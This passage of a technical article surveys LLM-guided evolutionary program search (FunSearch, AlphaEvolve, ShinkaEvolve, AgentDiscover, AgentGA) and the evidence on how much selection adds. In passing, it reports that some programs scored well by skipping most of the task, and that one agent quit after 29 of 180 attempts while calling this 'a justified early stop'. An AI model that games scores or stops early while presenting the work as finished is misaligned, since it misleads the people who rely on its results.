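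The scaffold picks two programs in this way and puts them into the prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second. An empty header for version 2 follows, which the model completes. The prompt leaves out the routine that builds the set and the function that scores it. The model can infer from the numbering that version 1 is an improvement, but it gets no scores for the two programs and no report on its own program afterwards.

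The evaluator runs the new function inside the fixed routine, within limits on time and memory, and counts the points. It receives no information about the program's parents. It also cannot measure how much improvement is still possible, because nobody knows how large a cap set can be in more than six dimensions. The scaffold discards programs that fail and stores the rest in their parents' island. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

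FunSearch carries out many such rounds at once, typically with 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators. Even so, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of 140 runs found a set of 512 points. They had more success searching instead for a recipe that combines small cap sets into large ones. The first such recipe raised the best lower bound on the growth of cap sets per added dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the evolved function, they noticed that it treated certain groups of three coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the next search to symmetric recipes, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Finding one of the symmetric recipes took about two million programs, and they estimated that repeating that search would cost \$800 to \$1,400.

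### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's cycle but relaxes most of its restrictions, as a comparison by Novikov and colleagues shows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to evaluate one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors in parallel |
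| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their scores, instructions and background material |
| Scores per program | One | One or several |

The model usually returns a list of edits instead of a complete program, each with a passage to find and the text that replaces it. The archive combines islands with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into bins by their characteristics and keeps the best in each bin, so unusual programs survive even if they aren't the best overall. The evaluator can begin with easy tests and stop early if a program does badly. A separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. The model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and these instructions evolve in their own database. When both of these last two options are on, language models write the program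 and part of the prompt and also determine part of the score, so the division of labour is less clear than in FunSearch.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Georgiev and colleagues then tried it on 67 problems, some only briefly. It rediscovered the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. They think it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

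They also found that it works best when small improvements in a construction change the score. For a problem about cylinders that should all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the cylinders that touch. Selection needs only a ranking of the candidates, which a count can provide in principle, but the ranking doesn't help the scaffold choose parents if nearly all candidates tie.

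Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, designed a more elaborate score. They used an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve to search for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, such that no three rows and three columns cross only at ones. Each program outputs two grids. The first must obey the rule and earns *c* points for *c* ones, 2*c* if it equals the record so far, or 4*c* if it beats the record. The second may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for having fewer violations than chance would produce. Their formula puts the chance level at about 446 violations for a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns with 116 ones. Since the first grid earns whole points, the half point can only break ties. The system found a grid of this size with 116 ones and no violations, which matches a proven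 upper bound and so settles the problem for that size. It also settled two other sizes, for less than \$30 each.

### Searches inside the search

In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the evolved program is a search procedure. The evaluator gives it a fixed amount of time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, and the best construction that any earlier program has found. The program's score is the quality of the best construction it has when the time runs out. Programs that search broadly tend to score well early in the evolutionary run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do so later. The final construction often comes from a series of programs, so the archive may not contain any single program that could produce it from scratch.

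When a generated program is itself a search procedure, one selection process runs inside another. The model usually writes the whole inner process, including the rule for which constructions to keep. In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), the model writes only three functions, which produce a construction, improve it, and disturb it by a given amount. A fixed loop does the selecting. It tries several starting constructions and keeps the best, then repeatedly disturbs and improves that one, with disturbances that go from large to small, and accepts only changes that don't make it worse.

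Kravatskiy and colleagues tested this by packing 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Their packing fits in a hexagon of side 3.9245, compared with 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve's. With more computing time but no further evolution, the same program also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. They ran a conventional loop for comparison, and its best program produced overlapping hexagons when given more than 11. One comparison on one problem can't settle much, but it bears on whether an evolved program pursues dense packings as such. Their program still worked when the number of hexagons changed, and some of the credit for this belongs to the loop, which they wrote themselves.

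### From a pattern to a proof

In its generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for a program that solves a problem at every size and scores candidates on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs generalized better when the prompt showed earlier solutions only for small sizes.

They used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The setting is again a grid whose lines wrap around, this time with a prime number *p* of positions on each axis. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the resulting sets, after adjusting for the size of the grid. In three dimensions, one program gave sets with

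$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The two leading terms were already known, so the improvement is slight.

No evaluator can test every prime, so a score could never prove this formula. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, which derived the formula and a proof of it. They checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes, then used AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, to translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

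In four dimensions, however, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. It was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. For Nikodym sets, a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a construction so complicated that Deep Think had trouble analyzing it. The researchers simplified it themselves and found a better one. In all these cases, people decided which results to pass to which system. The aim of covering infinitely many primes also came from them, since AlphaEvolve's evaluator rewarded small sets only for the primes on its list.

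### Proof search

AlphaProof looks like a controller. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes proving a theorem as a series of actions. Each action is a tactic, a short command that changes what remains to be proved, and each subtracts one point, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into two branches that need three and five tactics, the total is −5, because only the longer branch counts. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many points the rest of the proof will lose. This estimate substitutes for a graded score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had considered proofs out of FunSearch's reach because it was unclear how to score them in enough detail.

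But AlphaProof can undo any of these actions, because it saves each state of the proof and can return to any state it has visited. A bad tactic therefore wastes only computing time. Only a finished proof that passes Lean's check counts. *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection with a device that can teleport someone to any point in space and back. AlphaProof can jump back to any earlier state, but it can reach a new one only through a sequence of valid tactics. Its search is still much closer to selection than a real game of chess is. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry. For each of them, it spent two to three days training its network on variants of the problem, so its proposer, unlike FunSearch's, changed during the search.

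### Selection and control, part by part

As the circle-packing loop showed, a program-search loop as a whole is mostly selection by the criteria in *Selection vs Control*, but two of them fit less well.

A typical selection process can try any candidate directly, but a program-search loop can try only what the model is likely to write after reading the current parents, so the early rounds affect which programs it can reach later. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that a run can get stuck with a population that is hard to improve, which is one reason for using islands. In search mode, each program starts from the best construction so far, so its quality also depends on what the process tried before, which isn't supposed to happen in a typical selection process. In the loop that Bhan and colleagues built, a grid with 116 ones earns 464 points if the record is 115, but 232 if another program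 has already reached 116.

The individual parts are harder to classify. The evaluator only turns a program into a number, so it is neither a selector nor a controller. The rule that chooses parents is a selector, but it also helps control how the loop uses its model calls. FunSearch's rule is a fairly crude controller. It responds to scores, but it lowers its temperature according to the number of programs alone, whether or not the island is improving. Leleu and colleagues use a more responsive rule, which keeps statistics on the ideas that occur in high-scoring and low-scoring programs and uses them to decide which parents to favour. In the same number of rounds, it found better programs than simpler rules did, mostly because it learned which ideas to avoid.

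The model is the hardest component to classify. In each call it produces one program without listing or scoring alternatives, so from outside it doesn't appear to select. It isn't much of a controller either, because it gets no feedback from the evaluator until the call ends. It might compare options internally before it writes, but a loop that treats it as a black box would look the same either way.

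The evolved programs play different roles in different tasks. The priority function for cap sets is just a formula, a program in search mode is a selector, and some programs are controllers. For example, FunSearch evolved a function that assigns items of different sizes to bins as they arrive and can't move them later. On a simulated stream of 100,000 items, it used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard method. AlphaEvolve evolved a similar function that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of computing resources that would otherwise go unused. Its assignments affected only a simulator while it was evolving, but they have affected real jobs since Google deployed it.

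### The location of the objective

FunSearch defines its objective only in an evaluation function of a few lines, which returns the number of points in a set if the set is valid and nothing otherwise. The fixed routine enforces the rule about lines but never compares the sizes of two sets. The selection rule receives scores but no information about what they measure. The prompt mentions cap sets in a comment but doesn't include the evaluation function.

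AlphaEvolve's users also describe the objective in an English problem statement that becomes part of the prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who worked with the system, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Through this work, the experts exercised control from outside the search loop.

The English description influences what the model writes but doesn't determine what the archive keeps. In the matrix multiplication work, the prompt included a request for solutions close to whole numbers, while the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the method was exact. Whether or not a program followed the request, it could stay in the archive only if its rounded answer was correct.

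## How much each part of a selection loop contributes

Optimization power, measured in bits, offers a rough way to divide the credit for a result between a model and the selection that follows it. If the model writes *N* programs independently from the same prompt and the scaffold keeps the best one, selection adds about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, as it does with random draws, but here the baseline is the model's ordinary output. Two million samples, roughly what FunSearch needed to find one of its symmetric cap-set recipes, would add about 21 bits.

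A made-up case brings in the model's share. Suppose that one in 2<sup>40</sup> random programs is good enough for some task, and that one in 2<sup>12</sup> of the model's programs is. The bits then add up as follows:

$$\underbrace{\log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\text{random}}}}_{40} = \underbrace{\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{random}}}}_{28} + \underbrace{\log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\text{model}}}}_{12}$$

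The model supplies 28 bits and selection supplies 12, but the loop needs both. Twelve bits correspond to 4,096 samples, which have a 63% chance of including at least one success. A user who skips selection and accepts the model's first answer has a 1 in 4,096 chance of success. Without the model, the same search would take about a trillion random programs.

The split also depends on the baseline:

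| Baseline | Share that is good enough | Model's credit | Selection's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of characters | 1 in 2<sup>200</sup> | 188 bits | 12 bits |
| Random valid programs | 1 in 2<sup>40</sup> | 28 bits | 12 bits |
| Programs from an older model | 1 in 2<sup>15</sup> | 3 bits | 12 bits |

The credit given to selection stays the same because it is measured relative to the current model's output. It would fall if a better model or prompt made good programs more common.

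All this assumes independent samples, but a scaffold breaks that assumption when it puts earlier programs into the prompt. Suppose a promising half-solution turns up once in 64 samples, and with that program in the prompt, one new program in eight is good enough. The loop then needs about 72 samples, compared with about 4,096 for independent sampling. The result is still worth 12 bits relative to the original prompt, but 72 samples account for only about 6 of them. The rest come from the model's ability to improve a program combined with the scaffold's choice of which program to show it, and the sample count alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Feedback can also slow the search. If only one edit in 10,000 turns the half-solution into a success, starting over would take fewer samples.

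Measuring what feedback adds requires a controlled experiment. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) uses two controls for searches over programs that pack items into bins or plan a tour of cities. One is a walk of 100 steps that accepts every program the model proposes, so edits accumulate without selection. The other takes the best of 300 separate edits to the starting program. It uses as many evaluations as the full search, but no edit builds on another. Such controls are often missing. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems in recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on an equal budget.

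### Independent samples against a full loop

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested three methods with a budget of \$20 each on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate loop with islands and an archive, completed 500 to 800 rounds within the budget. Independent sampling generated up to 2,000 programs from a single prompt and kept the best. Sequential sampling generated 20 programs at a time, then added three from the last batch, chosen at random from those that had run successfully, to the next prompt along with their results. It started from scratch after every ten batches.

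Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. For packing 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve reached a sum of radii of 2.63598, sequential sampling 2.63590 and independent sampling 2.632. For the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the counts of four and six could easily change. Independent sampling also involves selection, but only once, at the end. The results therefore suggest only that repeatedly choosing parents added little on these problems at this budget.

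To see how independent sampling would do on smaller budgets, they calculated how often a smaller draw from their stored programs would have succeeded. If *c* of *n* programs match ShinkaEvolve, the chance that a random *k* of them include at least one match is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 matches among 2,000 programs, for example, 200 draws have about a 65% chance of success.

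Feedback mattered more in machine learning competitions, where a program's first draft almost never runs without errors. Neither simple method was usable until Gideoni and colleagues let the model debug its programs. Even then, independent sampling matched or beat a purpose-built system in only two of ten competitions, while sequential sampling did so in six.

The researchers, not a search method, made the change that had the largest effect in their mathematical experiments. The goal in one problem is to find how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values, so lower results are better. In the usual formulation, each candidate is a sum of four polynomial terms with a fixed decay. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best result from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched it. The researchers then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to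 keep the arithmetic stable. With the same \$20 budget, every method reached 0.3482.

This improvement is roughly twenty times the one AlphaEvolve's search had made, but it cannot be measured meaningfully in bits. All the methods had stopped at the same value, which suggests that the old formulation contains nothing better. If so, the share of old candidates that reach 0.3482 is zero, which makes the credit for the new formulation infinite, as it was for the thermostat whose heater would otherwise have stayed off.

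Prompts also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as where to place larger circles. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because their author had written them to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Independent sampling improved more when the prompt included a function that computes the best radii exactly. With that function, 1,000 samples were enough to find the packing that 2,000 samples had missed without it.

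### What a larger budget buys

A comparison of strategies at one budget may not hold at another. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three strategies using the same model on five tasks. The strategies are OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adjusts its search as it runs. Each strategy had 40 separate runs of 200 rounds on every task.

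The ranking of systems changed with the number of runs. On a task about sending data between computing sites cheaply, EvoX ranked last with a single run and first with the best of 40. On the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with the best of 40. The best way to divide a budget also differed between systems. On a scheduling task with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. Published comparisons typically use one to three runs, so some of their rankings may reverse with more.

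Georgiev and colleagues found a related trade-off in AlphaEvolve. With 20 parallel threads, it beat a published bound much sooner than with two but needed more model calls in total. A likely reason is that simultaneous calls can't build on one another's results.

Even the unit used to measure the budget can favour one side. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A loop's prompt includes earlier programs, so each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave the loops nearly six times the computation. By the calculation above, six times as many independent samples are worth about 2.5 bits.

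With equal tokens, and excluding programs that scored well by skipping most of the task, the loops' advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28%. The researchers concluded that the task mattered more than the strategy, because on the Heilbronn problem edits to a good program keep improving it.

A small percentage difference can correspond to a large difference in difficulty. For 26 circles, the best sum of radii before AlphaEvolve and the best since differ by less than 0.1%, so the loops' advantage of 1 to 4% in circle packing could amount to many bits.

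More samples may also stop helping. Each doubling of independent samples adds one more bit, but that bit may not improve the score. The last doubling in this comparison added nothing in circle packing, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on the data-transfer task. The loops were still improving when the comparison ended, so Oved and colleagues treat the loops' advantage as a lower bound.

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different field, where the model rewrites a problem so that a solver solves it faster. Independent sampling had the highest median speedup of any strategy, but it typically found its best version by round 26, while the others kept improving until rounds 48 to 78. Feedback may help little early on, when good programs are still common in the model's output, and more once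 they become rare.

### The rule that chooses parents

Most loops feed the best program back to the model, but they also keep archives, maintain islands and sometimes explore at random. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether these additions help. Their baseline repeatedly prompts the model for several edits of the best program so far and keeps any improvement. They rebuilt two well-known designs from this baseline one component at a time, which gave 30 strategies. They then compared these strategies on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

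No strategy reliably beat the baseline. The most promising one used a randomly chosen earlier program as the parent 20% of the time, but its advantage was no longer significant after a correction for the number of strategies tested (the *p*-value rose from 0.023 to 0.678). The full OpenEvolve recipe ranked last. Each strategy had only five runs per combination, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

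Switching strategies during the search did help. The best policy selected among searches, as each search selects among programs. It started 12 runs with various strategies and dropped the weakest after a quarter, a half and three quarters of a full run. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the baseline and 82.49% for a single strategy chosen at random.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used much the same rule as that baseline, with batches of 64 or 512 programs. In circle packing, the rule beat independent sampling with an equal number of model outputs, and 14 rounds of 512 programs improved the published record in the eighth decimal place. The rule also did best on a problem about overlapping functions, but showed no clear advantage on one about sums and differences of sets. Adding mechanisms for diversity or for combining solutions did not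 help. Keeping one good program can evidently help a lot, at least on some problems, and the rest of the archive may add little.

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a less favourable result for a loop that finds patterns in DNA. The full version required the model to state a hypothesis, predict the outcome, write code, test it and explain any discrepancy. Smith preregistered a plan to remove parts of this procedure. Seven of ten versions failed to beat independent draws from the same model and prompt, and the full version did worse than those draws while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt.

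There is some evidence that more elaborate machinery helps. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares a full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and with repeated prompting that carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. In packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. For 26, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to match it, so the full system saved at least one bit. The comparison covered all the AlphaEvolve problems in the benchmark, but the developers were testing their own system and used only one model. The results therefore don't outweigh the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, which covered four models, but they make it unlikely that the extra components are always useless.

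The choice of programs in the prompt also matters. In a test described in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), hiding the scores in AlphaEvolve-style prompts but keeping the best programs made little difference to performance. Performance collapsed when the prompt held randomly chosen programs with their scores. Selection seems to work here mainly by giving the model good code to imitate. Yet the sequential sampling of Gideoni and colleagues chose its programs at random and did well. This may be because it drew only on the latest batch and left out programs that had failed to run, though neither experiment tested this.

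### What the edits change

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the programs from 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, so most rounds produced branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines that earlier edits in the same lineage had deleted.

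They also returned to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its programs reached a median of 76% of the original program's score. The researchers infer that the improvement came largely from the contents of the prompt, which the earlier rounds had assembled. That may overestimate the prompt's contribution, since a new program could reach 76% without improving on its parent.

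Their test of numerical tuning is more informative. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, marked the adjustable numbers in each and used a standard optimizer to try 24 settings. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score the run eventually reached. A conventional optimizer could therefore have done much of the language model's work in the later rounds with far fewer resources.

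### The model and the people who instruct it

In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the strategy. With the baseline rule, the average result on the Heilbronn problem was 24.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 91.3% for one with 20 billion, although the larger model had a fifth as many attempts. The models came from different developers, so size alone may not explain the gap.

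A better model doesn't always justify its price, however. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. They tested both on an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted mirror images of itself, and the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were independent, the expensive model would be worth about one bit per call on this problem, and a user could get that bit for less money by making twice as many calls to the cheap model. Beating the published bound with the cheap model cost only a few dollars.

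The cheap model failed to find the most elaborate Nikodym sets, so how far extra samples can make up for a weaker model depends on the problem. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model produces worse ideas on average but adds variety, which helps when only the best result counts.

The balance between selection and the model has also changed between generations of systems. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve benefits from the strongest ones available and needs about a thousandth as many samples. If the problems were equally hard, the model and its richer prompt would now be supplying about ten bits that selection used to supply. The model can take over only so much in this way because, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out, a stronger model under a fixed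 search rule improves the candidates but not the search.

People also contribute through the prompt, and one AlphaEvolve experiment isolates this contribution unusually well. The task was to find a small Nikodym set in a finite plane of *q*<sup>2</sup> points, where *q* is the square of a prime. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane has a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps at that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment, adding to the prompt that it was possible to leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points.

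AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, and eventually reached the size in the hint. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of omitted points from around 94,000 to around a million. The hint gave a size but no method. The formula may have led the model to a known construction, or merely shown that its current approach couldn't be the best. The same system had failed without this information. More generally, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

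### Work without a goal

A part can contribute most of the result without having the goal. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted edits by type and found that those adding an outside software library were the most likely to help, with odds of improvement about 3.6 times as high as for other edits. A library of optimization routines may solve nearly all of a circle-packing problem, but it would optimize any other function that a program gave it.

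The model could be in a similar position. The 28 bits in the made-up case measure how often it writes a good program from a given prompt, and that number would be the same whether the model was pursuing dense packings or only continuing the text as its training favoured. The evaluator writes no programs, but reversing the sign of its score would make the same loop search for the worst packings.

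## Discovery systems in which a model steers the search

In the loops described so far, the scaffold decides which earlier programs the model sees, and the model only writes the next one. During 2026 several research groups gave the model both jobs. In an agent-led search, a model with tools decides what to revisit, test and submit. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe this change as promoting the model from proposer to planner.

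One argument for letting a model steer the search starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observes that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. A selection rule that a designer fixes before the run is human knowledge of this kind. No single rule is best for every problem, and the best one can change partway through a run. Language models also learn about the classical search algorithms in training and can program them when needed. None of this guarantees that a model will choose well among them, so the argument depends on experiments.

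### A session of AgentDiscover

AgentDiscover, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues presented in October 2026, runs a coding agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace on a computer. The workspace holds the current program, an instruction file, and any tools and notes from earlier sessions. A short briefing adds the best score so far and the target. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It queries a database that stores every past candidate with its score, its ancestors and the ideas behind it.
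2. It runs experiments, often with test programs that it writes itself. These don't count as submissions.
3. It records which idea it is using, edits the program, predicts the result in words and as a number, and submits.
4. A server runs the program in a separate sandbox that the agent can't enter, and returns the score with a steering message.

Ordinary code writes the steering message. The message shows the result beside the agent's prediction, gives the remaining distance to the target, and suggests a different idea if progress has stalled. From the fifth candidate on, it may add that a fresh session would probably be cheaper, because every model call rereads the whole conversation.

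The session ends when the agent judges that it is stuck or that continuing would use too many resources, or when it reaches a cap on time or candidates. Before stopping, the agent writes one lesson into the database, including what it learned from experiments that never became candidates. The scaffold then passes the database, tools and notes to a new agent.

Unlike a single model call in FunSearch, a session of AgentDiscover gets feedback from every experiment and submission and acts on it. It also can't recover the tokens it has spent. The session is therefore a controller in how it uses its budget, even though a bad candidate still does no harm.

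### Selection rules as queries

The database reduces each classical selection rule to a single query. For MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, the query returns the best candidate for each idea. For Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against less explored ones, it returns how often the search has visited each candidate's branch and how well that branch has done. The agent, as controller, can follow such a rule, combine it with another or ignore it.

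A database also saves the agent a lot of reading. In Meta-Harness, an earlier system whose agent improves the software around a model, the agent opens a median of 82 files per round to read about past attempts.

It is not known how AgentDiscover's agents choose. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not analyze whether the agents rediscover the classical rules or invent new ones, and the agents may often just edit the best program, as the simplest loops do. The data to answer this question should exist, because the platform logs which candidates each session retrieved, separately from the parents the agent declares.

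Other systems give the agent only some of these decisions. Vesper lets coding agents read the database, but a fixed rule picks the parent program before the agent starts. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoEvo*, let the agent decide when to read code, edit it, diagnose a problem, evaluate a candidate or stop. After each evaluation, their system writes a card that records the change, the gain and the reasoning. When the agent runs a diagnosis or asks for past experience, a fixed formula picks the card with the highest value of

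$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average gain credited to the card, *n* is how often the search has used it, *N* is the corresponding count for all the cards, and *c* sets how strongly the formula favours neglected ones. Suppose one card has an average gain of 0.3 after ten uses and another has 0.2 after two, so *N* is 12. With *c* = 0.1 the formula picks the first card, by 0.37 to 0.36. With *c* = 0.2 it picks the second, by 0.52 to 0.44. The agent decides what to do with the card, but it has no say in *c*.

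Qiu and colleagues tested AlgoEvo on six algorithm-design tasks against methods that used 500 evaluations each. AlgoEvo needed 33 to 39 evaluations on four of the tasks and 271 to 275 on the other two, which involve several interacting components. It had the best average result on all four tasks with a held-out test set.

AlgoEvo's saving in tokens was smaller than its saving in evaluations. On the task of planning a short tour of cities, it used 2.9 million tokens, compared with 3.2 to 4.3 million for its rivals. It used roughly ten times as many tokens per evaluation because the agent does much more reading and testing between evaluations. This is worthwhile when evaluations are slow, but when they take a fraction of a second, the count of evaluations makes the method look more efficient than it is.

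### How well AgentDiscover searches

Farahbakhsh and colleagues evaluated AgentDiscover on 24 problems: five in computer systems, six in mathematical optimization, seven past programming contests, two inequalities, two programs for graphics processors, one biology task, and a kernel-builder task that Anthropic once used to test job applicants. Its programs would have placed first among the original competitors in all seven contests.

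On the systems and optimization tasks, every method used the same model and submitted at most 100 candidates. AgentDiscover had the best score on seven of the eleven tasks and tied for the best on the other four, including the packing of 26 circles. CORAL, another agent-led system, matched or beat all three selection loops on every task. This is fairly good evidence for agent-led search, but the limit on submissions favours agents that can test ideas privately first.

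The kernel-builder task allows a fairer comparison because it limits spending. The aim is to make a program run in as few steps, or cycles, as possible on a simulated processor:

| System | Who chooses the past work to build on | Fewest cycles for \$100 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | Agent | 960 |
| EvoX | Rule that the system evolves as it runs | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agent | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | Fixed rule | 1,174 |
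| ShinkaEvolve | Fixed rule | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover had already reached 1,016 cycles after spending \$25. But EvoX beat CORAL, so putting an agent in charge of the search isn't enough by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute their system's advantage over CORAL to better context management. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little.

Without context resets, the cost of each call keeps rising. Resets may also free the agent from its earlier reasoning. In one run on the task of sending data cheaply between computing sites, every improvement came right after a reset. Across all the experiments, when a search had gone more than five candidates without progress, a reset raised both the chance and the size of the next improvement. However, the agents chose when to end many of the sessions, so the stalls that led to a reset may have differed from the others.

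AgentDiscover can also run a second agent between sessions, a meta agent that reads the transcripts and writes advice on how to search. The meta agent can't see the programs or the evaluator, and its instructions leave the search agent to choose what to try next. To test the advice, Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied runs at 15 points and gave it only to the copies. The next agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of cases with the advice and 33% without it. The adviser was a stronger model than the searcher, which may explain part of the benefit.

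### A genetic algorithm around the agents

Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, nest selection and control the other way round. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best earlier ones, selects the conditions in which autonomous agents start. These conditions form a seed, which consists of a task prompt and usually the archived workspace of one or two earlier runs. The ideal seed *c* is the one whose runs produce the best solutions on average:

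$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{score of the solution} \mid \text{the agent starts from } c\,\big]$$

The algorithm doesn't estimate this average. It runs each seed once, so a good seed can lose through an unlucky run.

AgentGA keeps three solutions, each in its own slot. In every round, it launches a fresh agent for each slot and asks for three new experiments. The prompt may be to refine a parent's solution, for example, or to merge two parents. The agent's best solution replaces the one in the slot only if it scores higher. The search ends after 20 rounds, or after three in a row without a new best score. The algorithm chooses what each agent inherits but doesn't make the agent read it. All the agents that inherited an archive opened it, and they typically spent about a seventh of their tool calls on it.

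Tan and colleagues tested the system on 16 past machine learning competitions, in which the task is to make predictions from tables of data. They also ran two controls with the same model and tools. In one, every agent started from scratch. In the other, a single agent worked in one long conversation and had permission for 180 attempts, the nominal allowance of a full AgentGA search. The score is the percentage of teams on the competition's leaderboard that the solution would have beaten:

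| Arrangement | Mean over 16 competitions |
|---|---|
| One long-lived agent | 61.20% |
| Fresh agents without inheritance, AgentGA's stopping rule | 65.76% |
| Fresh agents without inheritance, full 20 rounds | 67.25% |
| Full AgentGA | 71.13% |

The long-lived agent lost mostly because it stopped too early. In 14 of the 16 competitions, it stopped before using 90% of its allowance, after a median of 22.5 experiments. In one final report, the agent described stopping after 29 of 180 attempts as "a justified early stop". In 11 of those 14 competitions, AgentGA went on to find a solution with a better internal score. Tan and colleagues conjecture that models rarely train on tasks with hundreds of experiments and therefore conclude too early that they have finished.

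AgentGA ran 4.7 times as many experiments as the long-lived agent, at 20.7 times the cost in model calls, so the results don't show that it makes better use of a budget. A long-lived agent might have caught up if the scaffold had forced it to continue, but no control tested this.

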